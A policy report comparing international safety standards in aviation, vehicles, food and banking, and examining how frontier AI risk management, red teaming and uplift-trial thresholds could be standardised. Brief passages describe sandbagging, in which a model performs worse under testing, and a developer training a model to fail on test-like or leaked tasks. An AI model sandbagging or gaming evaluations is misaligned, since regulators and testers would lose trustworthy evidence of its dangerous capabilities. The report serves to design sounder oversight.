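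Ractopamine is a drug that makes pigs and cattle grow faster and leaner. The United States, Brazil and Canada, which export meat, wanted an international limit for it, while the EU and China banned their own farmers from using it. Codex members failed to agree on a limit in 2011. American officials blamed politics and said in a statement published by the US trade representative's office that the scientific evidence supported a limit.

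In July 2012, Codex adopted limits on ractopamine by 69 votes to 67, with seven abstentions, according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug*. 3tres3's *UN food safety body sets limits on ractopamine* gives the limits as 10 micrograms per kilogram in muscle, 40 in liver and 90 in kidney.

Neither side disputed that laboratories can measure ten micrograms of a drug in a kilogram of pork. They disagreed about whether that amount was safe and whether anyone should have to accept it. An independent expert committee had concluded that residues at these levels would not affect human health, but the European Food Safety Authority had objected in 2009 that the main study in humans had only six volunteers. Many European consumers and politicians also opposed growth-promoting drugs at any dose, so a better study would not have changed their minds.

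The Codex vote on ractopamine limits did not open the European market. Agence Europe's *Council concerned at authorisation for Ractopamine* (2012) reports that EU agriculture ministers deplored the decision that October and stressed that the EU strictly prohibited the use of such drugs and imports of meat from treated animals. The vote mainly gave exporters a better legal argument. Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* called it a big win for American, Brazilian and Canadian trade interests because it made foreign bans easier to challenge. A lenient international threshold for AI could likewise make a cautious government's stricter rules easier to challenge.

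China's ban on ractopamine eventually changed practice on American farms, despite the international standard. In 2019 Tyson Foods and JBS, two of the largest meat companies in the United States, told their American suppliers to stop giving the drug to pigs because the companies wanted to sell pork to China.

Most of Codex's work is less contentious. At the session where members split over ractopamine, it also adopted more than 20 new standards, many with several provisions each, according to USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012). Countries with very different food industries can agree on numerical limits when they broadly agree about the risk.

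### Bank capital, agreed in Basel and altered at home

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a group of central banks and bank supervisors, now from 28 jurisdictions, that has met in Basel, Switzerland, since the 1970s. It has no founding treaty and no legal power. Its best-known rule, from 1988, concerns capital, the money from shareholders and certain other investors that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors lose anything.

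The rule sets a minimum for a ratio:

capital ÷ risk-weighted assets ≥ 8%

The weights make riskier loans count for more. If a bank has €100 million in company loans at a weight of 100% and €100 million in mortgages at 50%, its risk-weighted assets are €150 million and it needs €12 million in capital. Over 100 countries adopted the rule, far more than belonged to the club. Banks had reason to show foreign regulators and lenders that they met a recognised minimum, and governments did not want foreign banks to undercut their own by holding less capital.

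After 2004 the committee let large banks estimate many of the risks with their own models, so the same loan could have different weights at different banks. In 2013 it compared how 32 large banks had assessed the same borrowers. The differences were enough to move some banks' capital ratios up or down by as much as two percentage points from a 10% benchmark, though most banks were within one point. Every bank was using the same threshold, but an 8% ratio could mean noticeably more safety at one bank than at another.

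Since 2012 the committee has also reviewed whether its members' rules match the standard, and it publishes a grade for each on a four-point scale. In 2014 it graded the United States "largely compliant", the second-highest grade, and the EU "materially non-compliant", the third. Among other things, the EU had reduced the capital that banks needed for loans to small businesses and exempted many derivatives contracts with companies from one of the capital charges. Despite the embarrassment, the EU kept both concessions in its next major banking law. The reviews make departures from the standard public, which Codex does not do, but the committee has no way to exclude a member as important as the EU.

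Adoption has also slowed. After the 2008 financial crisis the committee wrote a new set of standards, Basel III, and agreed the last part in December 2017. Members were to apply it from January 2022, but the committee postponed this by a year because of the pandemic. The EU began applying most of it in January 2025 and delayed the part on trading risks, first to 2026 and then to 2027. The United Kingdom chose January 2027. American regulators published their first proposal only in July 2023, after the revised deadline. Large banks campaigned hard against it, and in 2024 the Federal Reserve outlined a version that would have roughly halved the increase in required capital for the largest banks. The United States still had no final rule at the end of 2025.

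European and British authorities said they had postponed the rules partly because of uncertainty in the United States, since they did not want their banks to face tougher rules than American competitors. The 1988 rule had spread because of this same desire for equal treatment, which was now delaying its successor.

Compliance did not guarantee safety either. Credit Suisse reported a capital ratio of 14.1% at the end of 2022, using a stricter definition of capital than the 1988 rule. It collapsed the following March after customers lost confidence in it and withdrew their money. The ratio measures only a bank's ability to absorb losses.

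### The five features compared

The table compares the four fields, and frontier AI, on five features that seem to help a safety rule spread.

| Feature | Aviation | Vehicles | Food | Banking | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled measurement | Mostly | Yes for parts such as brakes, no for automated driving | Yes for residues, less so for health effects | Common formula, varying estimates | No for dangerous capabilities |
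| Commercial gain from alignment | Large, since airlines need foreign airports | Large, since one approval opens many markets | Large for exporters, small for countries with bans | Mixed, since banks also gain from lighter rules | Small so far |
| Treaty or club | Treaty with 193 members | Two treaties, one binding and one loose | UN body with voluntary standards | Club without legal powers | Voluntary standards bodies only |
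| Outside checking | ICAO audits governments | Authorities check manufacturers, before sale in Europe and afterwards in the United States | Importers check shipments | Members review one another's rules | Partial and uneven |
| Agreement on acceptable risk | Strong | Fairly strong | Weak for ractopamine, strong for many other limits | Strong on the minimum, weak on details | Weak |

Agreement on how much risk is acceptable seems to matter more than settled methods of measurement. Codex members split about evenly over the ractopamine limit even though the measurement was settled, while the main car-making powers supported rules for automated driving without settled measurement. Agreement on acceptable risk is easier to reach when the people who benefit also bear the risk. Everyone on an aircraft, including the crew, wants it to land safely, and an airline that crashes loses passengers. With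 ractopamine, farmers in exporting countries earned the extra money, while consumers elsewhere ate the residue.

A treaty helps, but governments also need a reason to comply. The 1988 Basel rule spread without a treaty, while 80% of ICAO's members struggle with a publishing duty that comes with theirs. Outside checks by ICAO and the Basel Committee can show that a government has fallen short, but whether it responds tends to depend on whether a large market or its own voters care about the result.

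Frontier AI has the beginnings of two of these features. Government institutes already evaluate some models, although no body audits how well governments supervise developers. Developers would also save money if one set of tests satisfied every country, but the saving would be small while so few countries require tests. Carmakers fear being shut out of a market, but AI companies, whose models are available online almost everywhere, have no real reason to fear this yet.

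The other three are mostly missing. SC 42 has no test for dangerous capabilities, and ISO and IEC could not make their members adopt one. Governments have not agreed on how much help with a biological weapon is too much, or on how sure a developer must be that its safeguards work.

### A hopeful and a sceptical reading

Automated driving is a good precedent for those who think international standards can work for frontier AI. Its regulators faced complex software, rapid technical change and no agreed test, so they required manufacturers to argue that their systems were safe and let an authority examine the argument. Frontier developers already publish safety frameworks. Without waiting for a perfect test, negotiators could agree on an international standard that requires developers to turn these frameworks into safety cases for each major model, with audits and reports on what happens after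 release.

The club could start small. About a dozen countries founded the Basel Committee, and many others adopted its first capital rule because they found it useful. Even fewer countries have companies that build frontier models, so an agreement among a handful of governments would cover most of the industry. These governments also have more in common than the two sides in the ractopamine vote. A pathogen released in an attack could spread to any country, including the one where the model was built, and no government wants amateurs to be able to carry out such an attack.

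A sceptic can accept nearly all of this and still object that the UN vehicle rules spread a method of arguing for safety, the safety case, without setting numerical thresholds. Two authorities can read the same safety case and reach different conclusions. If they disagreed about a frontier model, one country would allow its release and the other would demand stronger safeguards, which is roughly the situation a common threshold was supposed to end.

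Automated driving also has an unusually convenient benchmark. People already accept the risk of sharing the road with human drivers, so regulators could require the computer to drive at least as well. The hypothetical biological-weapons test has a comparison group too, the volunteers with only a search engine, but the comparison measures only how much the model adds. It can't show whether 1.5 times is acceptable, because there is no level of biological-weapons risk that people already accept.

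Experience will also help AI regulators less. Commercial aviation had 85 accidents in 2025, most of them without deaths, and investigators can learn from each. Car regulators will have a steady stream of minor collisions to study. AI developers can learn in the same way from failed attempts at misuse, if they detect them and report them honestly, but regulators can't wait to learn from the worst outcomes because those must be prevented from happening even once.

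The banking record may be the most discouraging for a threshold that costs companies money. The Basel Committee was respected, had a formula and published reviews, yet the major economies still softened or postponed its rules when their banks complained. Frontier AI companies matter at least as much to their home governments as banks do. If the United States or China delayed a costly safety threshold, other countries would have the same excuse the EU and the United Kingdom used.

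On this evidence, the optimist is probably right about audited safety management and the sceptic about numerical thresholds. Governments could change the commercial incentive fastest, because it depends on what they are willing to refuse. Mexico reformed its aviation law to regain full access to American airports, and American pig farmers gave up a legal drug to sell to China. If a few large markets refused untested frontier models, developers would have a similar reason to want one common test. Those markets would have to be willing to follow through, which would be much harder than refusing pork if their hospitals, banks and software companies already relied on a model.

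## Which frontier safety requirements can be written as standards

A frontier safety requirement usually combines several kinds of content, and some are much easier to standardise than others. In the hypothetical biological-weapons rule, the definition of "basic training in biology" is vocabulary. The duties to look for the danger before release and to name the person who decides are part of a risk management process. The two groups of volunteers and the graders who don't know who wrote which plan make up an evaluation method. The layout of the test report is a reporting format, the filters and the protection of the weights are safeguards, and the figure of 1.5 is a threshold.

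### Six layers of content

ISO and IEC have published or begun something for every layer except thresholds, which are the hardest.

| Layer | Main international documents | Stage | How specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | ISO/IEC 22989 and its amendment on generative AI | Published, with the amendment due in March 2027 | Exact definitions |
| Risk management process | ISO 31000, and ISO/IEC 23894 for AI | Published | Steps to follow, with no set list of dangers |
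| Evaluation methods | ISO/IEC 42119 series | Parts 2 and 3 approved for publication, parts 7 and 8 under development | General techniques, few or no fixed quantities |
| Reporting formats | ISO/IEC 25870, on incidents | Working draft, due in October 2027 | 36 data fields |
| Safeguards | ISO/IEC 25568, on risks in generative AI | Under development | Guidance only |
| Thresholds | None for dangerous capabilities | | |

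Process standards are the most mature. ISO 31000 sets out steps for managing risk in any organisation, and ISO/IEC 23894 applies them to AI. In 2025 SC 42 added ISO/IEC 42005, which gives guidance on assessing an AI system's impact, and ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). Auditors can therefore already check a developer's management procedures against international standards.

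The evaluation documents are broad. ISO/IEC (2025) describes part 2 of the 42119 series as an overview that matches testing techniques, many from ordinary software testing, to the stages of an AI system's life. Part 3 covers checking a system through simulation, mathematical proof and other analysis. Both parts cite tests by MLCommons, a non-profit engineering consortium, as examples of standardised methods. Part 7 is about red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a system into harmful behaviour. Work on it began in April 2025, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from DIN, Germany's standards body. SC 42's plan put tests for systems that keep learning after release at least five years away.

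ISO/IEC 25870, a planned standard for reporting AI incidents, is more concrete. It is based on the OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, which has 29 criteria for describing incidents and which the OECD asked SC 42 to turn into a standard. In *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, the project's editor, Michael Garris, counts 36 data fields in the working draft, most of them about the harm and the system involved. Near misses count as incidents, so two developers could describe a failed cyberattack in the same form. The draft leaves open which incidents a developer must report, who reports them and to whom. Leaving those questions to legislation is sensible, because laws such as the AI Act and California's SB 53 already impose reporting duties, and a common form would let officials in different places compare the reports they receive.

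SC 42 has much less on safeguards. A proposal on the Bureau of Indian Standards website, apparently an early version of ISO/IEC 25568, covers guidance on analysing and controlling generative AI risks. A developer can follow guidance selectively without breaching any requirement.

### What the developers' frameworks could add

Standards committees could fill some of these gaps from the developers' own frameworks. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, October 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with international risk management standards. The University of Oxford's AI governance initiative led and published the work. The team chose these five frameworks because they were among the longest established, and did not rank them by quality.

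The documents on the other side of the comparison were ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894, ISO/IEC Guide 51 (which advises committees on writing about safety) and ISO 14971 (on risk management for medical devices). The team compared the two sides at each stage of risk management, from assigning responsibility and setting criteria, through finding and analysing risks, to deciding what to do and applying safeguards. It used published documents and acknowledges that companies may do more internally than they disclose.

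The frameworks and the standards have the same outline. Both make senior people responsible and call for judging risks against criteria, applying safeguards where necessary and making later revisions. Some frameworks also match the standards in finer detail. Microsoft assesses risk before and after it applies safeguards, as Guide 51 recommends, and a committee of OpenAI's board oversees the managers who handle risk.

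The frameworks tend to leave out their reasoning. Most don't define risk, few explain the choice of thresholds, and they rarely show how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of real harm. If a model solves 60% of a set of hacking exercises, a reader can't tell how much more likely a serious attack has become. Several developers describe their assessments as "holistic" without explaining how they combine the results of different tests.

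Existing standards define risk differently, so a developer would have to choose between them. ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes a late product launch. ISO 14971 defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. This definition suits frontier safety better because it focuses on harm to people.

The standards provide a thorough procedure but little that is specific to frontier AI. ISO designed them for systems with a particular use and normally reviews them only every five years. ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51 do not explicitly cover the reporting of serious incidents. Risk management standards rarely provide for tests by outsiders, or for the quick check that Anthropic and Microsoft use, which leads to a fuller test only if it finds warning signs. ISO/IEC 23894 and similar standards have little on filters against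 misuse, or on staged release, in which a developer gradually widens access to a model.

Guide 51 ranks safeguards by priority. The designer should first make the product itself safe, then add guards, and rely on information for users only for the risks that remain. For a frontier model, this might mean first leaving dangerous material out of the training data, then adding filters, and relying on terms of use last. No developer has to follow that order, but it would be a good starting point for a committee that wanted to do more than list options.

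Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the strengths of both. Under their proposals, a frontier standard would require developers to justify each threshold, connect it to the severity and likelihood of harm, and state in advance what a test result could lead to, such as stronger safeguards or no release. Developers would still choose the thresholds, but outsiders could examine the reasoning as well as the numbers.

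### ISO/IEC 42119-8 on benchmarks and red teaming

SC 42's most relevant project on testing is ISO/IEC 42119-8, which covers generative AI systems that take a text prompt and return text. Singapore proposed the project, and according to IMDA and Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), it builds on Singapore's own tools, including the AI Verify toolkit and a starter kit for testing applications based on language models.

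The proposal stage for ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 closed on 10 June 2025, according to *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, a page from Serbia's standards body, ISS. A year later, ISO still listed the project at the preparatory stage, with a draft from the working group. Singapore calls it the first international standard of its kind, but it will be only a technical specification, which the European duty of identical adoption does not cover.

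The document covers benchmarks and red teaming. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule that the tester fixes in advance. In red teaming, people or other models invent prompts as they go, looking for weaknesses that nobody had listed. The drafters plan to explain each method's strengths and limits, and how to interpret and document the results. They took account of current practice, including the joint tests that government AI institutes have run.

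The proposal reproduced in BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8* is mainly about everyday problems with chatbots. It lists invented facts, toxic language, misinformation, bias and leaks of sensitive data. It expects red teaming to uncover "potential for misuse", but does not name biological weapons or help with cyberattacks. It covers only attacks through prompts, which excludes data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data, and model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs that data from the model. It is also unclear how well a document about text inputs and outputs would cover an AI agent that spends hours running commands on other people's computers, which is how a capable model might carry out a cyberattack.

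The drafters intend to leave out specific quantities, and the proposal gives the minimum number of prompts as an example. That number can decide the result. Suppose a prompt asking for dangerous help gets past a model's safeguards in 5% of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that a tester finds the weakness at least once in *n* attempts is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If a single attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding, 50 independent attempts have about a 92% chance of producing at least one success. Two testers could therefore both follow a qualitative standard and reach opposite conclusions about the same model because one stopped early.

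Singapore's agencies expect the standard to make results more reproducible and easier to compare. It probably will, since better documentation would let readers see that one tester made a single attempt and another made 50. One reason to avoid fixed numbers is that a number of prompts that suits one generation of models may be far too small for the next. Still, a government that wanted to rely on the results would have to set the numbers itself, and governments might choose different ones.

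### A preliminary item on AI safety

SC 42 has also worked on the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, which concerns safety in an older engineering sense. It deals with functional safety, meaning the parts of a system that keep it from causing accidents. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes the second part of the series, which covers both AI used inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect against failures of an AI system. An engineer could use it for an AI-controlled emergency brake, but it does not address models that could help someone build a weapon.

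A newer item on "the safety of AI models, systems and applications" could come closer to frontier safety. Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026), the page for a podcast recording in May 2026, describes it as a preliminary work item led by Gealy. He is the standardisation lead at SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk.

A preliminary item commits SC 42 to very little, since it would still have to pass the proposal vote to become a project. Z/Yen gives no scope or timetable. The title is promising because it includes models as well as the systems companies build on them, whereas ISO/IEC 42119-8 covers only systems.

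Gealy also edits ISO/IEC 42119-8, co-edits the European risk management standard for the AI Act and co-wrote the Oxford comparison. The comparison's recommendations are therefore a reasonable guess at what he wants in the new document. But an editor can't decide the contents alone, and countries that see frontier safety as a matter for governments could keep the document general or stop it from becoming a project.

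### A cyberattack test written three ways

Suppose SC 42 wants developers to test, before release, whether a model could help people carry out cyberattacks. It could write the requirement as a process standard, a method standard or a performance requirement. The wording and figures below are hypothetical.

A process standard could read, "Before release, the developer shall identify how the model could assist cyberattacks, assess the risk by suitable methods, compare the result with documented criteria, and have a senior executive approve the decision."

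A developer could comply by giving the model a multiple-choice quiz on computer security and setting a criterion that the model must not be able to shut down a national power grid without human help. If the model passes and the executive signs, an auditor would find every document in order. Yet the same model might be able to help a criminal gang break into hospital computer systems. The developer could also identify that danger, record its view that the model's benefits outweigh it, and release the model. Ziosi and colleagues found that Microsoft similarly weighs benefits against remaining risk in its framework, although it combines this with capability tests and safeguards.

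Written as a method standard, the requirement could read, "The developer shall disable the model's refusals, give it specified hacking tools and ten attempts at each of 40 simulated company networks that were not in its training data, and report how many networks it takes over."

A quiz would no longer satisfy the requirement, and two competent laboratories should get similar results. But a developer that reports the result complies whether its model takes control of 35 networks or none, and it could release the model the same day it publishes the result. Regulators and customers would at least know how many networks the model took over in testing.

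The developer could also influence the score through details of the method that the standard leaves open. If the standard did not set the number of attempts, as ISO/IEC 42119-8 probably would not, the developer could try each network once and report a much lower score. If it did not specify the tools, the developer could choose poor ones. Google's framework addresses this by testing models with the kind of additional software that users might build around them. A standard could require the same, though somebody would have to keep the list of tools up to date.

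Written as a performance requirement, the rule would be "The developer shall not release a model that takes over more than two of the 40 networks, unless expert testers with the same tools cannot take over more than two once the model's safeguards are active."

Under this version of the requirement, a developer whose model takes control of 35 networks in testing has to add effective safeguards, reduce the model's abilities or withhold it. The requirement doesn't prescribe a particular safeguard, so developers can use a better one as soon as it exists. This is the only version under which a bad test result can prevent a release.

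Even so, a developer could comply with the rule and release a dangerous model. A model that takes over only two test networks might be excellent at writing fraudulent emails or finding flaws in phone software, neither of which the test measures. The developer could also train the model to fail on networks that resemble the test, much as Volkswagen programmed cars to lower their emissions during testing. The rule also doesn't cover use of the model inside the company, where it could cause serious harm without being released.

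The performance requirement also has drawbacks. Security companies break into their clients' networks, with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do, and they would want the abilities that the rule restricts. The committee would also have to explain why it chose two networks rather than one or five, which the other versions would not require.

### The case for starting with process

A process standard is the most realistic place to start. Much of the text already exists, since developers' frameworks have the same outline as ISO 31000, and a committee can agree on the steps of risk management without agreeing on how much risk to accept. A process standard should also last longer than one built around 40 particular networks, which might be obsolete within months. A duty to justify a threshold still makes sense after the latest models have mastered the test it was based on.

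But the developer with the quiz and the power-grid criterion would pass a loosely written process standard, and its certificate could do harm. Customers and officials who don't read the standard might take the certificate as evidence that the model is safe. A government under pressure to act could also cite the standard to put off a stricter rule.

A stricter process standard would make this harder. It could require the developer to publish its criterion before the test, explain why the test is relevant, have outside experts review both, and state which result would stop the release. The developer would have to defend its quiz in public. In a state with a law like SB 53, it could also face penalties if it adopted the criterion in its framework and then ignored it.

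But a developer that published a lenient criterion, explained it and kept to it would still comply. An auditor who can only check that the developer followed its own procedure would have to certify it, so someone outside the company must be able to reject the criterion itself. Under the UN rules for automated driving, the approval authority can do this by refusing a safety case that it finds unconvincing.

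## Whether evaluation thresholds can be standardised

A common threshold would let outsiders reject a developer's criterion as too lenient. A developer that tested for cyberattack capability with a quiz, and counted only attacks on national power grids as dangerous, would have to use a test and a limit chosen by others. But a standards committee has to decide what to measure before it can set a limit.

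### Compute, capability and risk

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act sets a threshold based on the computing power used in training. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations has high-impact capabilities and therefore poses a systemic risk. The developer must then notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model, but it can argue that its model is an exception.

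A common approximation for the computing power used in training is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Of all the thresholds for AI, training compute is the most like a physical measurement, such as the size of a plug. A model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) trained on 20 trillion tokens (pieces of text) needs about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the limit of 10^25. Two auditors with the same training records should get nearly the same answer, and the developer can calculate the figure before training begins.

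Training compute is a poor guide to danger because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from each operation. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Unless the law counts computation that Anthropic's figure leaves out, some of the most capable models on the market fell outside California's definition in the law's first year.

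A capability threshold is more closely tied to the harm because it depends on what a model can do, or what people can do with its help. The best-known example is "non-expert uplift" in biology, where a model gives people without specialist training substantial help towards making a weapon. Someone has to test for this, and test results are noisier than the result of a calculation.

A risk threshold sets a limit on the harm itself, usually stated as a probability. British safety regulators, for example, generally treat a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 as the most that an industrial site should impose on a member of the public. The systemic risk tiers in the EU's Code of Practice come closest to this for frontier AI. For each of four risks (loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), a developer that signs the Code's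 safety chapter must define measurable tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must also explain how it uses the tiers to judge whether the risk is acceptable.

The Code's risk tiers are mostly capability thresholds. Developers must define them by what a model can do, but estimates of risk are optional. Each developer writes its own tiers, so two companies can both follow the Code and stop at different levels of capability.

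### Four wordings of one biology threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists non-expert uplift in biology as a "High" capability. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published similar thresholds that year.

| Developer | Who receives the help | What the help must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Enable them to create a known biological or chemical threat, through "meaningful counterfactual assistance" |
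| Anthropic (May 2025) | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Significantly help them to make or obtain a weapon and use it |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Actors with low to medium resources | Add expected harm on a severe scale in set scenarios |
| Meta (February 2025) | Actors with low or moderate skill | Uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario, at the highest of its levels |

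None of these thresholds includes a number. If a model helped a biology graduate plan a known weapon, it would probably cross OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds. Google DeepMind would also have to estimate how much harm would follow. Meta could put the model below its highest level if a rival's product already offered the same help, because the model would not be the only cause.

The consequences also differ. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model with a High capability. At the next level, Critical, it halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model is Critical in biology if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can be connected to equipment and produce a threat without human intervention. OpenAI's leaders make these decisions with advice from an internal group. A standard that copied OpenAI's wording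 would leave each company's leaders to decide what "meaningful" meant.

OpenAI's wording does specify a baseline. It compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, before chatbots were widespread. This is awkward for testers, who have to keep the control group away from search engines that now include AI answers. But a baseline that is updated as new tools are released is worse. In a hypothetical series of models, the share of volunteers who succeed rises from 20% to 28%, then to 36% and 44%. Each model adds eight points to the one before, so none would cross a ten-point threshold, although together they more than double the success rate.

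### An uplift trial without a verdict

In another invented example, a regulator requires extra safeguards if a model adds more than ten percentage points to the share of volunteers who complete a planning task with a harmless organism. Of the 50 volunteers without the model, ten succeed (20%). Of the 50 with it, 17 succeed and the graders disagree about one more plan, which they count as half a success, so the rate is 35%.

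The difference is 15 points, which looks like a clear breach. But with so few volunteers, luck matters a lot. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary between repeats of the trial, is:

√(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 50 + 0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.088

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way, from roughly −2 to 32 points, so the result is compatible with a model that gives no help and with one that more than doubles people's chances.

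The ten-point threshold can determine whether the model needs safeguards only when combined with another rule. The table shows three possible rules and how often each would require safeguards in trials of this size.

| Rule | Verdict in this trial | If the model truly adds nothing | If it truly adds 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards if the measured difference is above 10 | Safeguards | About 10% of trials | About 70% |
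| Safeguards only if the whole interval is above 10 | No safeguards | Almost none | About 8% |
| Safeguards unless the whole interval is below 10 | Safeguards | About 75% | About 99% |

The second rule requires the regulator to prove that a model is dangerous, and most dangerous models would pass. The third requires the developer to prove that its model is safe, and three in four harmless models would fail. Two countries could adopt the same test and the same ten-point threshold but reach opposite verdicts on most models because they chose different rules.

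Only a much larger trial would help. If the true difference is 15 points, the regulator needs about 1,200 people in each group for an 80% chance that the whole interval will lie above ten. At five days each, that is 12,000 days of work for one model. Clearing a harmless model would take about 250 people per group for the same chance. Testers could also recruit in batches and stop once the answer was clear, provided they adjusted the statistics for checking the results repeatedly.

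The third rule is probably the best for a standard because it puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, who can add the safeguards or recruit more volunteers if a small trial is inconclusive. The other rules give developers a reason to keep trials small, or at least no reason to enlarge them. However, a start-up with a harmless model might not be able to afford the larger trial.

The committee would also have to choose whether to express the threshold as a difference or a ratio. The earlier hypothetical threshold was a ratio, 1.5 times the control group's score. A model that raises the success rate from 2% to 4% doubles it but adds only two points, while one that raises it from 60% to 80% adds 20 points but multiplies it by only 1.33. A difference is easier to connect to harm because it shows how many more attempts would succeed.

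### How hard the testers try

A trial measures the model only as the testers used it, even with thousands of volunteers. If they leave its refusals in place, give it poor tools or teach the volunteers little about using it, the score will be too low. An early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full elicitation, a serious effort to draw out everything a model can do, as a feature shared by the three company frameworks it compared. But a developer that wants to release its model has little reason to raise the score by the last few points.

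Test results may also understate what a model can do. OpenAI's framework addresses sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in a test than it would in real use. The company must overcome the sandbagging or use a cautious upper estimate of the model's capabilities.

A standard could reduce the problem by setting a minimum effort, such as requiring testers to remove the model's refusals, supply specified tools and give each volunteer a set number of hours of coaching. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what a frontier assessment should disclose, including the system tested, its tools, the elicitation methods, the resources available and the checks on the results. With this information, a reader could at least recognise when testers had made little effort.

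Laboratories that measure chemicals often check their equipment on a reference sample whose contents they already know. AI testers could check their evaluations in a similar way, using an older model with fixed weights. If the experts who wrote the standard had found an uplift of 12 points with that model and a new laboratory found only four, the laboratory would have to explain the gap before anyone trusted its other results.

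Testers will tend to make only the minimum effort required, and better techniques will keep appearing after the test. A margin can partly compensate for this. If later testers usually find five more points than the first ones did, a regulator concerned about ten points should set the threshold at five. This makes an already demanding trial harder to pass, but it is more honest than treating the first score as the model's limit.

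### Tests that saturate or leak

A test saturates when nearly every model gets nearly full marks. It is then no longer useful for ranking models, but it may still work as a threshold. If every new model really does help amateurs build weapons, they all need the safeguards and should all cross the threshold.

Thresholds are harder to standardise when the test is only a proxy for the danger. A multiple-choice virology exam is cheap to run, and a model that fails it badly probably can't guide an amateur through an experiment, but a model that scores 98% may not be able to either. Once all models pass, the exam can't separate those that need safeguards from those that don't, and developers will argue, with some justification, that a high score is weak evidence of danger.

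A model that has seen the test questions in its training data usually scores higher, and on a test for dangerous capabilities a higher score brings more duties. An accidental leak therefore tends to cause false alarms, which are safe but burden the developer with unnecessary duties. Deliberate use of leaked questions is worse, because a developer could train its model to fail on them and leave its other abilities intact.

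Exam boards deal with similar problems by replacing their questions and keeping the new ones secret. They reuse some old questions in each new paper to adjust for its difficulty. A standard could specify how to write new tasks and compare them with the old ones, without publishing the tasks. This works less well when models' abilities change quickly, because the old tasks may all be too easy to link the two versions. Publishing the tasks does less damage to an uplift trial than to an exam, because the volunteers still have to do the work, but a trial costs far more to repeat.

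### Details too dangerous to print

Because anyone can obtain a published standard, it would have to leave out the sensitive parts of a biological test.

Testers can minimise those parts by using harmless substitutes, such as the safe organism in the invented trial. The public document could contain the design, the statistics and the qualifications of volunteers and graders. An authorised laboratory would hold the tasks and marking scheme. To show that two laboratories used the same version, the authorised laboratory could publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents.

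A fingerprint proves that the files match, but it doesn't show that the test is any good. Countries without access to the restricted part would have to trust those that have it, and independent scientists couldn't easily find mistakes. Substitutes have a weakness too, because a model might be more or less helpful with the harmless organism than with the dangerous one. Secrecy is therefore a serious problem for biology tests. It matters less for tests of cyberattacks on simulated networks, where testers can retire a task and then publish it.

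### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

None of these repairs would tell a committee to choose ten points instead of five or 20. An uplift score is only one part of the risk:

extra attacks per year = serious attempts per year × uplift

An uplift of ten percentage points means about one extra attack per decade if one group in the world reaches this stage every year, and one per century if one group does so every ten years. Both figures rest on the optimistic assumption that the trial predicts real attempts. Intelligence agencies may have some idea of the number of attempts, but a standards committee doesn't, and somebody still has to decide whether the model's benefits justify one extra attack per century.

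The vote on ractopamine showed that countries can be evenly divided over such a choice even when the measurement is exact. OpenAI has asked governments to establish shared safety bars for when and how AI development should slow or stop. Governments are the right bodies to decide this, because voters can remove a government that chooses badly but have no such power over a technical committee.

Standards can contain numbers that are political choices. The Basel Committee agreed on 8% for bank capital, and Codex has adopted many food limits without much argument. In those cases, members' views were close enough for a compromise to hold. Governments' views may be equally close on AI help with biological weapons. They are likely to be further apart on cyberattacks, because many governments want the same capabilities for their own security services.

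### One method with national numbers

Governments that cannot agree on a threshold could still agree on the test. The EU's cigarette rules, for example, use ISO test methods but set the EU's own limits.

An international standard for the uplift trial would specify the volunteers, tasks, coaching and report, but leave the threshold to each government. Japan might require safeguards at ten points of uplift and Brazil at five. A developer could run one trial and send the same report to both governments. A government that chose a stricter threshold could also better defend itself against a trade complaint, because the standard would permit that choice.

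However, the method can't be completely separated from the threshold, because the closer the result is to the threshold, the larger the trial must be. With a measured difference of 15 points, about 150 people per group are enough to put the whole interval above Brazil's threshold of five. Japan's threshold of ten would require about 600 per group, and a threshold of 14 would require almost 15,000. A standard therefore can't fix the group size without considering the thresholds that governments might choose.

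A standard should require developers to report the full counts and the uncertainty interval, and it should state which side has to prove its case. It could also limit thresholds to a few values, such as 5, 10 and 20 points, so that a developer could plan one trial for several countries. If each government set its own rule of proof as well as its own threshold, countries would share little beyond the laboratory work.

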